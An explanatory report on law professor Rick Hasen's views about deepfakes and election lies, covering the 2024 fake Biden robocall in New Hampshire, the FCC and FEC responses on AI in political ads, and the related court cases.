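# Rick Hasen on AI deepfakes in the 2024 US elections

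## Hasen's views on deepfakes and election lies before 2024

Richard L. "Rick" Hasen is a professor of law and political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a leading scholar of American election law. He writes the Election Law Blog and directs UCLA's Safeguarding Democracy Project, which holds events and publishes reports on keeping American elections free and fair. Deepfakes were one of the worries he followed through the 2024 US campaign. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Two federal agencies come up repeatedly: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

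Hasen had published most of his views on deepfakes and election lies by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

### What he thought deepfakes would do to voters

Hasen's fullest early statement of his views is his essay *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* (2020), which began as a lecture in October 2019. Its main example is a genuine recording, the "Access Hollywood" tape, on which Donald Trump bragged about groping women. The *Washington Post* published the tape in October 2016, and Trump apologised within a day or so. About a year later, according to *New York Times* reporting that Hasen cites, Trump was telling a senator and an adviser that the tape was not authentic. Hasen doubted that anyone who had followed the story believed this, but he expected a later candidate in the same position to be believed more readily, because by then voters would know that software could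 produce such a tape.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named this effect the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. Hasen described a real example in a talk recorded by the University of Virginia's law school (UVA Law, 2022). When documentary footage seemed to tie Trump's associate Roger Stone to the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, Stone called the footage deepfakes.

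Following the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, Hasen mainly feared that voters would discount everything, including true reports, though he did not rule out mass deception. He explained this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one (a lemon) offer a price that allows for the risk. At that price, owners of good cars stop selling, so the share of lemons rises and the price drops again. Hasen argued that the same would happen to news, because people who cannot tell real footage from fake will pay less for all of it, and honest reporting costs more to produce.

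A prediction like this is hard to check by counting deepfakes, because a few fakes and a lot of talk about them could cause the predicted harm.

### Why he did not want a general ban

The main legal obstacle to banning political lies is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*. The defendant had falsely claimed to have received a military medal for bravery, a crime under the federal Stolen Valor Act. The Court struck down the Act without a majority opinion. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that false statements as such fall outside the First Amendment, as obscenity does. He wrote that the normal answer to a lie is counterspeech, meaning true speech in reply. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a less strict test and reached the same result. Breyer granted that political lies are more likely than most to change what people do,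 but he thought prosecuting them especially dangerous because a criminal case could itself swing an election. Justice Alito would have upheld the Act, but even he called it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on matters of public concern.

Hasen read the three opinions together as showing that the Court was unanimously sceptical of laws that punish false campaign speech. The case was about a medal, so the justices' comments on politics were not binding, but anyone defending a general ban on political lies would still have to explain away all three opinions.

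In *Cheap Speech, Freedom of Speech, and the War Against Disinformation*, an essay on Hasen's later book, Marshall (2022) accepts that there may be good grounds for protecting some false speech but wants the Court to stop pretending that truth will win in the end. Hasen agrees that the marketplace of ideas is failing. His own objection to a ban is that somebody has to decide what is false, which would remain a problem even if the Court overruled *Alvarez*. Trump routinely called ordinary reporting "fake news", and an agency under a president like that could declare its critics liars.

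### Two remedies built to fit *Alvarez*

The first is a ban on knowingly false statements about when, where or how people vote. If the law sets the election for Tuesday, officials don't have to exercise judgment to determine that a post telling Democrats to vote on Wednesday is false. Hasen cited *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, as support. The Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." Hasen also wanted to require large platforms to remove such posts, though he admitted that *Mansky* did not go that far.

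His ban is also narrower than the footnote because it would not cover statements that are misleading but not false. He recalled a flyer in University of Wisconsin dormitories that told students to vote "at the polling place of your choice". The flyer was misleading because a ballot cast at the wrong place would not have counted, but he read it as containing no false statement. He thought it might be impossible to write a law that covered it without risking political censorship.

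The second remedy is a labelling rule, a legal duty to tell the audience that content was altered or made with AI, without banning it. Hasen's version would require social media companies and other websites with many users to use the best reasonably available technology to find synthetic video and audio and mark it "altered". The label would depend on whether the recording had been changed, not on whether its message was true, so jokes and smears would get the same label.

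Hasen's proposed label deals with *Alvarez* but raises a problem under the compelled speech doctrine, which limits the government's power to make people say things. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Court struck down notices that California required of "crisis pregnancy centers" but left room for required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial in a commercial setting. Hasen put his label in that category because platforms are businesses and whether a clip has been altered is a matter of fact.

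Hasen wanted to avoid the problems he saw in California's 2019 deepfake law. In the 60 days before an election, the law barred people from distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate with actual malice and the intent to hurt the candidate or deceive voters, unless the clip was labeled "manipulated". It exempted satire and let candidates seek injunctions. Hasen objected that no one could reliably say what counts as satire, that "manipulated" is pejorative rather than descriptive like "altered", and that an injunction may amount to a prior restraint on speech.

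Hasen's proposed labeling requirement has a practical weakness, which he partly conceded. The technology to detect the best deepfakes did not exist in 2020, though he hoped heavy investment would produce it. His lemons argument depends on viewers trusting unlabeled content, so if detectors catch clumsy fakes but miss good ones, the rule makes the good ones more credible. A duty on platforms also doesn't cover fakes spread by other means, such as the robocall in President Biden's cloned voice at the start of the 2024 election season.

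### How far he doubted the Supreme Court

In 2020, Hasen thought the government "likely" had the power to require labels, although his essay's title suggests deep pessimism about the justices. He was more worried about a third proposal, on campaign money.

Federal law then required disclosure mainly for spending by candidates and political committees, ads that expressly urged a vote, and some broadcast ads that named a candidate shortly before an election. Russian operatives could buy an online ad calling Hillary Clinton "a Satan" without triggering these rules. Hasen wanted to require anyone who spent more than a set amount to influence voters through social media, including with bots, to disclose who was paying. The threshold would be low enough to cover the roughly $100,000 that Russia spent on Facebook ads around the 2016 election. He believed existing precedent supported such a law,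 but Justices Kennedy and Scalia, the conservatives who had defended disclosure, had left the Court. Justices Thomas and Alito worried about harassment of donors, and Hasen thought the newest justices, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, might side with them.

Hasen also feared that "siloed justices", who get their news from partisan sources, would disagree about basic facts, such as how common voter fraud is, when they decide voting rights cases.

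By April 2022, Hasen also had doubts about labelling rules. He told the UVA Law audience that such a rule "could run into the compelled speech doctrine", and that the Court's approach to free speech would probably lead it to the wrong answer in many such cases. He still thought the rule should survive, but he seems to have become less confident that judges would uphold it. Court rulings on state labelling laws would soon begin to test that view.

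### The argument of *Cheap Speech*

Hasen's book *Cheap Speech: How Disinformation Poisons Our Politics—and How to Cure It*, published in March 2022, discusses deepfakes as part of a larger economic account. The term "cheap speech" comes from a 1995 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who predicted, with some optimism, that the internet would let almost anyone publish. Hasen gives it a second meaning, speech that is "both inexpensive to produce and often of markedly low social value," as quoted in *Confronting Misinformation in the Age of Cheap Speech*, Kosseff's (2022) review of the book. He uses the term to describe an information market in which falsehood crowds out reliable news.

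Hasen's argument is roughly that publishing used to be expensive, so newspapers and broadcasters decided what most people saw. The internet removed that cost, but it also took away the advertising that had paid for reporters. Reporting is still expensive because it needs journalists, editors and fact-checkers, while inventing a story costs almost nothing, and a website full of invented stories can look as good as the local paper's. Voters therefore see more falsehoods and have fewer trusted sources to check them against, which is the lemons problem again. Candidates who once needed the approval of party leaders can now raise money through five-dollar online donations, and appeals to outrage bring in more.

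Hasen's boldest claim is that the January 6 attack would probably not have happened if the country had been just as polarised but had only the technology of the 1950s. His evidence is that Trump used Twitter more than 400 times in under three weeks to dispute the 2020 result, and that supporters organised through Facebook groups. This evidence is suggestive, but the claim can't be tested. Kosseff credits Hasen with admitting that it is unclear how large some of these harms are, partly because platforms let researchers see so little.

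The legal programme in Hasen's book is modest. It includes labels on altered video, a ban on lies about voting mechanics, disclosure of funders, competent election administration, limits on using personal data to target political ads at individuals, and antitrust law for platforms that have grown too powerful. He opposed laws in Florida and Texas that would have forced platforms to carry politicians they had removed. In a podcast recorded just before publication, Scholars Strategy Network's *Episode 234* (2023), he summarised his view on altered video: "I don't propose limiting it. I propose labeling it."

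Both narrower remedies drew objections. The ban does not cover claims that an election was "rigged" or "stolen", so, as Kosseff points out, it would leave alone much of the lie that fed January 6. The law professor Guy-Uriel Charles thought the ban was still too broad and wanted it to cover only officials, candidates and parties. At the UVA Law event, Hasen answered with the case of a Trump supporter who was not a public figure and whom prosecutors accused of telling Black voters that they could vote by text message or hashtag. According to the indictment, about 5,000 people tried. Hasen did not know how many of them learned of the mistake in time, but on the facts alleged his argument is stronger than Charles's, because an unknown person can deprive people of their votes just as a candidate can.

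Hasen's case for labels, which he had been recommending for two years, was weaker because it rested on a guess about how viewers would react. At the same event, Citron, whose work on deepfakes he had relied on, said she had no faith in labels. He conceded that the social science was "mixed, at best" and that Facebook's labels on Trump's posts in 2020 had almost seemed like endorsements. He said a plain "altered" label on the screen would at least make people think twice, and that he would like money to run an experiment to test this.

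In *Motivated Reasoning, Post-Truth, and Election Law*, a reply to the earlier essay, Charles (2020) argued that Hasen had misdiagnosed the problem. In Charles's view, voters can still find facts but filter them through party loyalty, and courts have long dealt with election lies. Marshall adds that many people come to the marketplace of ideas for affirmation or entertainment. Hasen answered at Virginia that perhaps 25 or 30 percent of the public is beyond reach and that his proposals are for the rest. The objection seems stronger against labeling deepfakes than against banning false election dates. Such a ban helps even the most partisan voters, because they want the right date, but someone who enjoys a fake video of an opponent may not care what the label says.

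Hasen expected little from Congress and not much more from the Court, so he relied heavily on private institutions. He wanted users and employees to press platforms to act against people who encourage violence or relentlessly attack fair elections. But he did not want platforms to remove everything doubtful, and he criticised Twitter for hiding the *New York Post*'s 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop. He also called for subsidies for local reporting, a voluntary seal for outlets that follow journalistic standards, and bar association discipline for lawyers who lie about elections.

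### What the 2023 panel recommended

In September 2023, a committee of 24 scholars, election experts and others, chaired by Hasen, published the Safeguarding Democracy Project's *24 for ’24*. The recommendations are the committee's, and its members came from different political camps and signed in a personal capacity.

The last of the panel's 24 recommendations concerns AI. The panel asked federal agencies to prepare election officials and voters for AI risks and to invest in defences against AI-enhanced cyberattacks on election systems. It wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to take the lead by bringing together AI developers, researchers, civic groups and election officials before the vote. Deepfakes were one of the risks it listed, along with floods of machine-written messages to election offices and records requests from constituents who do not exist. Elsewhere,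 the panel suggested that training for journalists cover AI tools "if possible" and urged election offices to adopt .gov web addresses, which are hard for impostors to copy.

Meta, X and Alphabet had recently cut the teams that handle harmful content, and YouTube had begun to allow denial of the 2020 election result. The panel urged the companies to keep their capacity to address false information about "when, where, and how people vote", while taking care not to suppress robust political speech. It also asked them to publish risk assessments well before the election and give researchers secure access to data, and it called for legislation if they refused.

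Hasen had wanted to outlaw these false statements, but the panel left them to the companies' own policies. Its 24 recommendations include neither of Hasen's legal remedies, a labelling law and a criminal ban on lies about voting. The members had set out to find measures "broadly acceptable across the political spectrum".

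## The fake Biden robocall and the FCC's ruling on AI voices

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a phone call that seemed to come from President Biden. A voice like his complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary ("What a bunch of malarkey") and told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The voice said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans put Donald Trump back in office, and that "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

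### Who made the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, wrote the script for the robocall. In the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that fined him, the FCC reconstructed the weekend's events from emails, texts and an interview with him. On Saturday morning Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician, who used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions in little more than an hour, for a fee of $150. On Sunday a firm called Voice Broadcasting began calling the voters on Kramer's list, and by 7:12 p.m. it had placed 9,581 calls. Nobody knows how many people listened, though Kramer spoke of 5,000 registered Democrats.

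The calls appeared to come from Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued over the calls, identifies her as the owner of the number shown on the caller ID. Biden was not on the ballot, because the national party had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the calendar, and Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found her number in that campaign's FEC filings. He told investigators that he chose it because people are more likely to answer a New Hampshire number. The recording also gave her number for people to call if they wanted to be taken off the list, so confused voters called her all through dinner.

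The magician told his story to NBC News on February 23, and Kramer admitted his part three days later. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI, but that is hard to reconcile with what he did at the time. The morning after the calls, he texted the magician a news story about them with a long "shhh", and he then kept quiet for a month, until the magician exposed him. Kramer had done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said it had known nothing about the calls.

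Hasen noted the outcome of the FCC's case in a blog post on September 27, 2024, the morning after the agency finalized its fine. The post reproduces the headline and opening of a Reuters report and is tagged "cheap speech" and "chicanery". The first tag is the title of his 2022 book, so he evidently saw the call as part of the problem he had described there. His legal reasoning about such lies comes from his writing about other cases that year, and AI was not the central issue in any of them.

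### What the FCC decided about AI voices

Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, which is an agency's statement of how existing law applies. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand, and it has a similar rule for mobile phones. Congress defined neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice". In the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and that a stored message played by an AI system is prerecorded in the ordinary sense. This reasoning applied whether or not the voice imitated a real person.

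A caller who uses such a voice therefore needs the "prior express consent" of the person called, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing. The message must also begin by stating who is responsible for it. State attorneys general and the people called can sue callers who break these rules.

The ruling is narrow. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024) that it neither bans AI nor requires consent for AI-written text. It also does not cover videos or social media posts. It applies whether or not a message is true, so a candidate needs voters' consent to call them with a clone of his own voice, even to announce the correct polling hours. The rule does not apply to a volunteer who lies to voters on a live call. Callers who have consent do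 not have to disclose that a voice is synthetic. The FCC later proposed requiring that disclosure on calls and made a separate proposal about political ads.

The ruling made a limited change, mainly closing off an argument that an AI system able to hold a conversation counts as a live caller. The TCPA had covered recorded messages, like the one in New Hampshire, for more than thirty years. In 2023 the FCC had used the statute to fine two other political operatives, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, about $5.1 million for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. The agency had also suggested in November 2023 that the statute already covered voice cloning. On January 16, 2024, five days before the fake Biden calls went out, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this.

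### Why the FCC fined Kramer for spoofing

The FCC based the $6 million fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans spoofing, or knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, of breaking the TCPA, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

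Kramer broke that law by displaying Sullivan's number. The Act would still have applied if he had used a human impressionist instead of a cloned voice, but not if he had shown his own number, however good the imitation of Biden was. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive and as a reason for a heavier penalty. Its staff checked 3,000 of the calls, started from $1,000 for each and doubled the total because they judged the conduct egregious. One commissioner dissented.

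Lingo settled in August 2024. It agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and to check its customers and their caller ID information more carefully. Kramer never answered the charges and told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

### Hasen's case for punishing lies about voting

Hasen's preferred law would target the lie itself by banning deliberate falsehoods about when, where or how to vote. He defended the idea in a friend-of-the-court brief to a federal appeals court in February 2024. Protect Democracy (2024), an advocacy group, and a Yale clinic filed the brief for him in the case of Douglass Mackey, a Trump supporter accused of telling Black voters in 2016 that they could vote by text message. Hasen argued that the First Amendment does not protect anyone who spreads "knowingly false information about voting mechanisms and procedures" in order to disenfranchise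 people (quoted in The Intercept, 2024).

His main authority was the footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) about messages meant to mislead voters. It is weaker support than it looks, because the Court did not need the remark to strike down Minnesota's ban on political clothing at the polls. The items in dispute included buttons reading "Please I.D. Me". As The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, recounts, the state argued that activists had designed them to confuse voters about whether they needed photo identification. The wording is a request, not a false statement, but it can lead readers to a false conclusion. So the justices seem to have had in mind messages that mislead without being false, which Hasen's ban would not cover.

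He got better support in June 2024, when the Michigan Supreme Court decided *People v. Burkman*, a criminal case against the same two men over robocalls intended to deter Black voters. Michigan law made it a crime to deter voters by any of several listed methods or by any "other corrupt means or device". Read literally, that phrase could cover much ordinary campaigning, so the court narrowed it instead of striking it down. When a defendant's conduct is only speech, and no established exception to free speech applies, the phrase now covers only "intentionally false speech that is related to voting requirements or procedures", made in an attempt to deter or influence someone's vote.

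Hasen welcomed the decision on his blog, under a headline stating that the court had held it constitutional to punish such lies, and noted that it was relevant to Mackey's appeal. The headline is fair, but it could leave a reader thinking that Burkman and Wohl had lost, when the court had sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the narrowed law covered their calls. Two justices dissented in part, as Hasen reported, because they did not think the statute's wording allowed the new reading, and they did not address the First Amendment question.

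The dispute in Mackey's case was more about the statute than the constitutional principle. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who generally takes a broad view of free expression, accepted in his *Amicus Brief Related to the Mackey "Vote-by-Text" Meme Prosecution* that the First Amendment probably tolerates narrow, clearly defined bans on knowing lies about election procedures. But prosecutors had charged Mackey under Section 241, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law that makes it a crime to conspire to injure or intimidate people in the exercise of their federal rights. The law doesn't mention lying or elections. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the civil liberties group TechFreedom, told The Intercept that a targeted federal law could probably reach what Mackey did, but that the government's reading of Section 241 was "awfully broad".

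Hasen proposed that courts narrow Section 241, much as Michigan's court narrowed its own law, so that in cases about speech and voting it covers only lies about when, where or how people vote. That would address the concern about political censorship. It would be a weaker answer to the complaint that the statute gave no fair warning, because a person reading Section 241 in 2016 would not have found Hasen's limit in it.

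### Two cases without AI

Mackey's posts are a very clear example of Hasen's point. Americans cannot vote for president by text message, and an official can say so without making a political judgment. Hasen returned to the case in Slate in April 2024, under a headline suggesting that Mackey, who posted as "Ricky Vaughn", might finally be about to "face the music".

A harder case arose that June, when a Democratic super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) ran a 30-second ad in Pennsylvania that opened with the words "MAGA PATRIOTS: LISTEN TO OUR PRESIDENT". The ad showed genuine clips of Trump calling mail voting corrupt and fraudulent, then urged viewers to stand with him against it. A line at the bottom named the sponsor as "Pennsylvania Values". By then Trump's campaign wanted his supporters to vote by mail, and its lawyers demanded that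 the group withdraw the ad, which they compared to Mackey's posts. Section 241, the law used against Mackey, was also one of the laws under which Trump was then facing federal charges.

In *A Democratic Super PAC's New Trump Ad Might Be Borderline Criminal* (2024), also for Slate, Hasen called the group's actions "despicable" but doubted that they were illegal. The ad never misstated when, where or how to vote. It implied that Trump still opposed mail ballots, which might have been untrue, but Hasen said this was hard to know because Trump had recently called mail voting "treacherous". It also implied that the message came from Trump's own side. Hasen left open whether one clip, in which Trump falsely claimed that ballots had turned up in creeks, might count as a lie about how people vote, and he advised the super PAC to find good lawyers.

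Hasen deserves some credit for consistency, because he applied the test he had urged against a Trump supporter to Trump's opponents and was doubtful about convicting them. But his other main remedy, a labelling rule based on whether a clip has been altered, would not have covered the ad, because its clips were real.

### Did "save your vote" state a falsehood?

The robocall falls somewhere between Mackey's posts and the Pennsylvania ad. What follows applies Hasen's test to it, but the analysis is not his.

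The case for calling the robocall a lie about voting mechanics depends on the word "save". People save things they would otherwise use up, so a listener could easily conclude that anyone who voted on Tuesday would have no vote left in November. That is false, and Kramer, who had spent decades in campaigns, knew it. The FCC read the script this way and found that it "falsely conveyed" that a person could not vote in both elections. State prosecutors made the same allegation. On this reading, the call misdescribed the voting rules as Mackey did, and its claim was just as easy to check.

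The fake Biden voice never said that voting in the primary would stop anyone from voting in November. It gave the correct date of the primary and no wrong place or method of voting. Most of the script was familiar political argument that turning out would help the other party and that the real contest was in November. With Biden off the ballot and the national party refusing to recognise the result, an honest Democrat could have made the same argument in nearly the same words. "Save your vote" might then have meant only that this primary wasn't worth voting in.

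Many listeners probably took the false meaning, and Kramer probably wanted them to, but Hasen's test requires more than that. He had excluded the Wisconsin flyer about voting "at the polling place of your choice" from his ban, and that flyer seems, if anything, closer to a false statement about procedure than the robocall does. His ban therefore probably doesn't cover the robocall either. The *Mansky* footnote, which refers to messages "intended to mislead", would cover it more clearly than either Hasen's rule or Michigan's.

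The call did contain one plain lie, that Biden was speaking. But Hasen's treatment of the Pennsylvania ad suggests that he did not count disguising the speaker as lying about how to vote. Banning that kind of lie would take a law against impersonation, which New Hampshire had.

### How the cases ended

New Hampshire announced criminal charges against Kramer in May 2024. His trial combined cases from several counties, and he faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. On June 13, 2025, a jury in Laconia acquitted him on all counts, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted on the stand that he arranged the calls. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), his defence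 was that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had disowned, was only a straw poll. On the impersonation counts, his lawyers argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so this one is weak evidence about what "save your vote" means. Jurors who accepted the straw poll argument would not have had to decide whether the message was false. The result on the impersonation counts is more discouraging for anyone who hopes existing law can deal with deepfakes, because the charge failed even though the voice was a copy of Biden's and the script included a word he was known for using.

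In March 2024 the League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call brought a civil suit against Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation, a sister company of Voice Broadcasting, and later added Voice Broadcasting. The plaintiffs agreed to drop Lingo in March 2025, and the two sister companies settled soon afterwards, promising measures to keep such calls off their systems. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued that October, a magistrate judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws on political calls. His criminal acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims arose under different statutes and required less proof.

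Each voter was to receive $7,500, the total of $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. Judge Steven McAuliffe adopted the recommendation, as The Center Square reported, and permanently barred Kramer from running similar schemes. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway.

The judgment gives little support to Hasen's argument. The TCPA claim depended on consent, and the state claims depended on a missing disclosure and the call's disguised origin. The Voting Rights Act claim came closest to addressing what the message said, but it relied on the theory that Kramer had tried to intimidate or coerce voters, which is a strained description of a call in a friendly voice asking people to stay home. The magistrate judge also only assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs may sue under that section, which other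 courts disagree about. Because no one argued the other side, none of these points was tested much.

Mackey's appeal was the best chance for a federal court to rule on whether the First Amendment protects false voting instructions like his, but the Second Circuit decided the case on other grounds. In July 2025 it reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. Posting the false instructions was not enough by itself to prove that, even if he meant to stop people from voting.

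No court in these cases rejected Hasen's constitutional argument, and one state supreme court supported it, but neither prosecution produced a conviction that stands. The Second Circuit's decision also exposed a gap that narrowing Section 241 could not have closed, because the law punishes only conspiracies and does not cover a person who posts the wrong election date alone. To punish that person, Congress would have to pass a targeted statute, which Cohn, a critic of the prosecution, thought it probably could write.

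## Proposed labels for AI in political ads and their fate in court

The FCC's robocall ruling of February 2024 did not address campaign ads. That summer the agency proposed a labelling rule for ads on radio and television, while the FEC considered a petition to treat some deepfakes as fraud under existing campaign law. Neither agency had imposed a new requirement by election day. State legislatures did pass laws, and federal judges have since struck down three of them.

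### The FCC's proposal for radio and television

Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, announced the proposal on May 22, 2024, in *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024). The commission voted in July to seek public comment, and the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the details on August 5.

The rule would have applied to every radio and television station that airs political ads, and to cable and satellite services for only the programming they control. It would also have covered American studios that send programs to foreign stations for broadcast back into the United States. Both candidate ads and issue ads would have been included, in state and federal races.

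The FCC's proposal would have required a station selling airtime to ask the buyer whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would announce, just before or during the ad: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could instead show the words on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the picture's height. In either case, the station would also put a notice in its online political file, the public record of who asks to buy political airtime. The FCC did not propose to ban anything.

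The FCC's proposed rule let stations rely on the buyer's statement about whether an ad used AI. Stations therefore avoided the detection problem that weakened Hasen's proposal for an "altered" label, but the rule relied on the honesty of whoever had made the fake. The FCC asked for comment on what a station should do if a credible third party reported AI in an unlabelled ad, but did not commit to an answer.

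The definition covered any machine-generated image, audio or video that depicts a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event or situation. The FCC listed messages in the candidate's own voice in several languages among the benefits of AI, but a candidate who used AI that way would have had to run the same announcement as one who invented footage of an opponent. The civil liberties group FIRE (2024) argued that such labels would probably mislead viewers and that campaigns would use the complaint process against each other. It also saw a dilemma for broadcasters, because federal law forbids them to censor candidates' ads. Hasen also wanted his label to apply whether or not the message was true.

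The proposed rule did not cover online ads because the FCC has no jurisdiction over streaming, social media or the web, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*. The headline of Swenson's *FCC introduces effectively toothless proposal that would regulate AI everywhere except streaming* (2024) understates the gap because it mentions only streaming. A campaign could have run the same ad with the announcement on television and without it on YouTube.

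Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, voted against the proposal. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, tied it to an effort by the Democratic National Committee to change the rules just before an election. Neenan (2024), in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, reported that Carr said in October, while the comment period was still open, that he did not expect a rule before the election. Carr became chairman in January 2025, which left the proposal with little chance of adoption.

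### Public Citizen's petition to the FEC

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the FEC to use the existing federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. Under that ban, a candidate, or someone working for a candidate, may not pretend to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The ban also prohibits anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

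Public Citizen's first request failed in June 2023, when the commissioners deadlocked along party lines. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*, the Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson said that its backers "should take this up with Congress". Public Citizen filed a new petition in July, and in August the commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments. They received more than 2,000.

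The petition asked the FEC to treat deliberately false AI content about an opponent as fraudulent misrepresentation. The theory was roughly that a candidate who fakes a video of an opponent is speaking in the opponent's name. Candidates would have had a defence if they clearly disclosed that AI had generated the content and that it did not show real events. In practice, candidates would have had to label such content or face a fraud penalty.

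Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC, thought the theory misread the statute, which in his view forbids lying about who is behind a message but not about what an opponent said or did. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* draws on the FEC's past cases. In 2000, a Republican congressional campaign in California mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on what looked like the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, with the true source in tiny print on the envelope's back flap. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law. It did not find the same for a website that damaged a candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad had made it. By Cooksey's reasoning, a deepfake in an ad that names its real sponsor would generally be legal under this statute. He compared such a deepfake to defamation,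 which state courts handle.

Cooksey seems to have the better reading, since the statute is about purporting to act *for* someone. Even on Public Citizen's reading, the law would have covered little because, as Public Citizen conceded, it does not apply to outside groups unless they are raising money. That leaves out the fake Biden robocall. The call fits the FEC's definition of a "damaging" message, which is one intended to suppress votes for the person impersonated. But Steve Kramer was not a candidate, the campaign he had worked for denied any part in the call, and he did not ask anyone for money.

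On September 19, 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined to make a rule. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explains that the statute is "technology neutral" and that the agency will apply it case by case. The commissioners also adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of how they read existing law. It confirms that the ban applies whether a person uses AI, forges a signature or lies, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The vote was 5–1, with the Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, dissenting, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported.

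The other two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called the interpretive rule an important bipartisan step in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*. Cooksey stressed that it was non-binding guidance and prohibited nothing new, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024), a notice from the political consultants' trade association, AAPC. When the draft came out, Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* had accused the FEC of preparing to "punt". That criticism is fair on the main point. Few people doubted that forging a letter with AI is as illegal as forging one by hand, but the rule does not settle whether a fake of an opponent counts as fraud when the ad names its true sponsor.

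### The fight over which agency could act

Cooksey (2024) had also tried to stop the FCC, telling Rosenworcel in a June 3 letter that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on political ads and that the FCC's version would be compelled speech. He relied on a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on political fundraising mail. He also asked her to delay any rule until after November 5, arguing that new requirements a few weeks before the vote would confuse campaigns and deter stations from carrying ads.

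Three days later his own vice chair wrote to Rosenworcel to support her, arguing that no single agency could deal with AI in elections and that each should make rules within its own field (Weintraub, 2024). Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Gets the Go-Ahead* quotes the FCC's answer that the FEC does not oversee radio and television stations and has no power over state and local races or independent issue campaigns.

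The 1988 decision gives Cooksey a serious argument about ads in federal races. The argument is much weaker for a governor's race or a ballot measure, where the FEC has no rules for the FCC to contradict. His letter also told the FCC that the FEC was already considering AI in its own process. In September he voted to close that process on the ground that the FEC lacked authority. The two positions can be reconciled, because the power to require sponsors' names is different from the power to police deception, but accepting both would have meant waiting for Congress to act.

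### What Hasen posted

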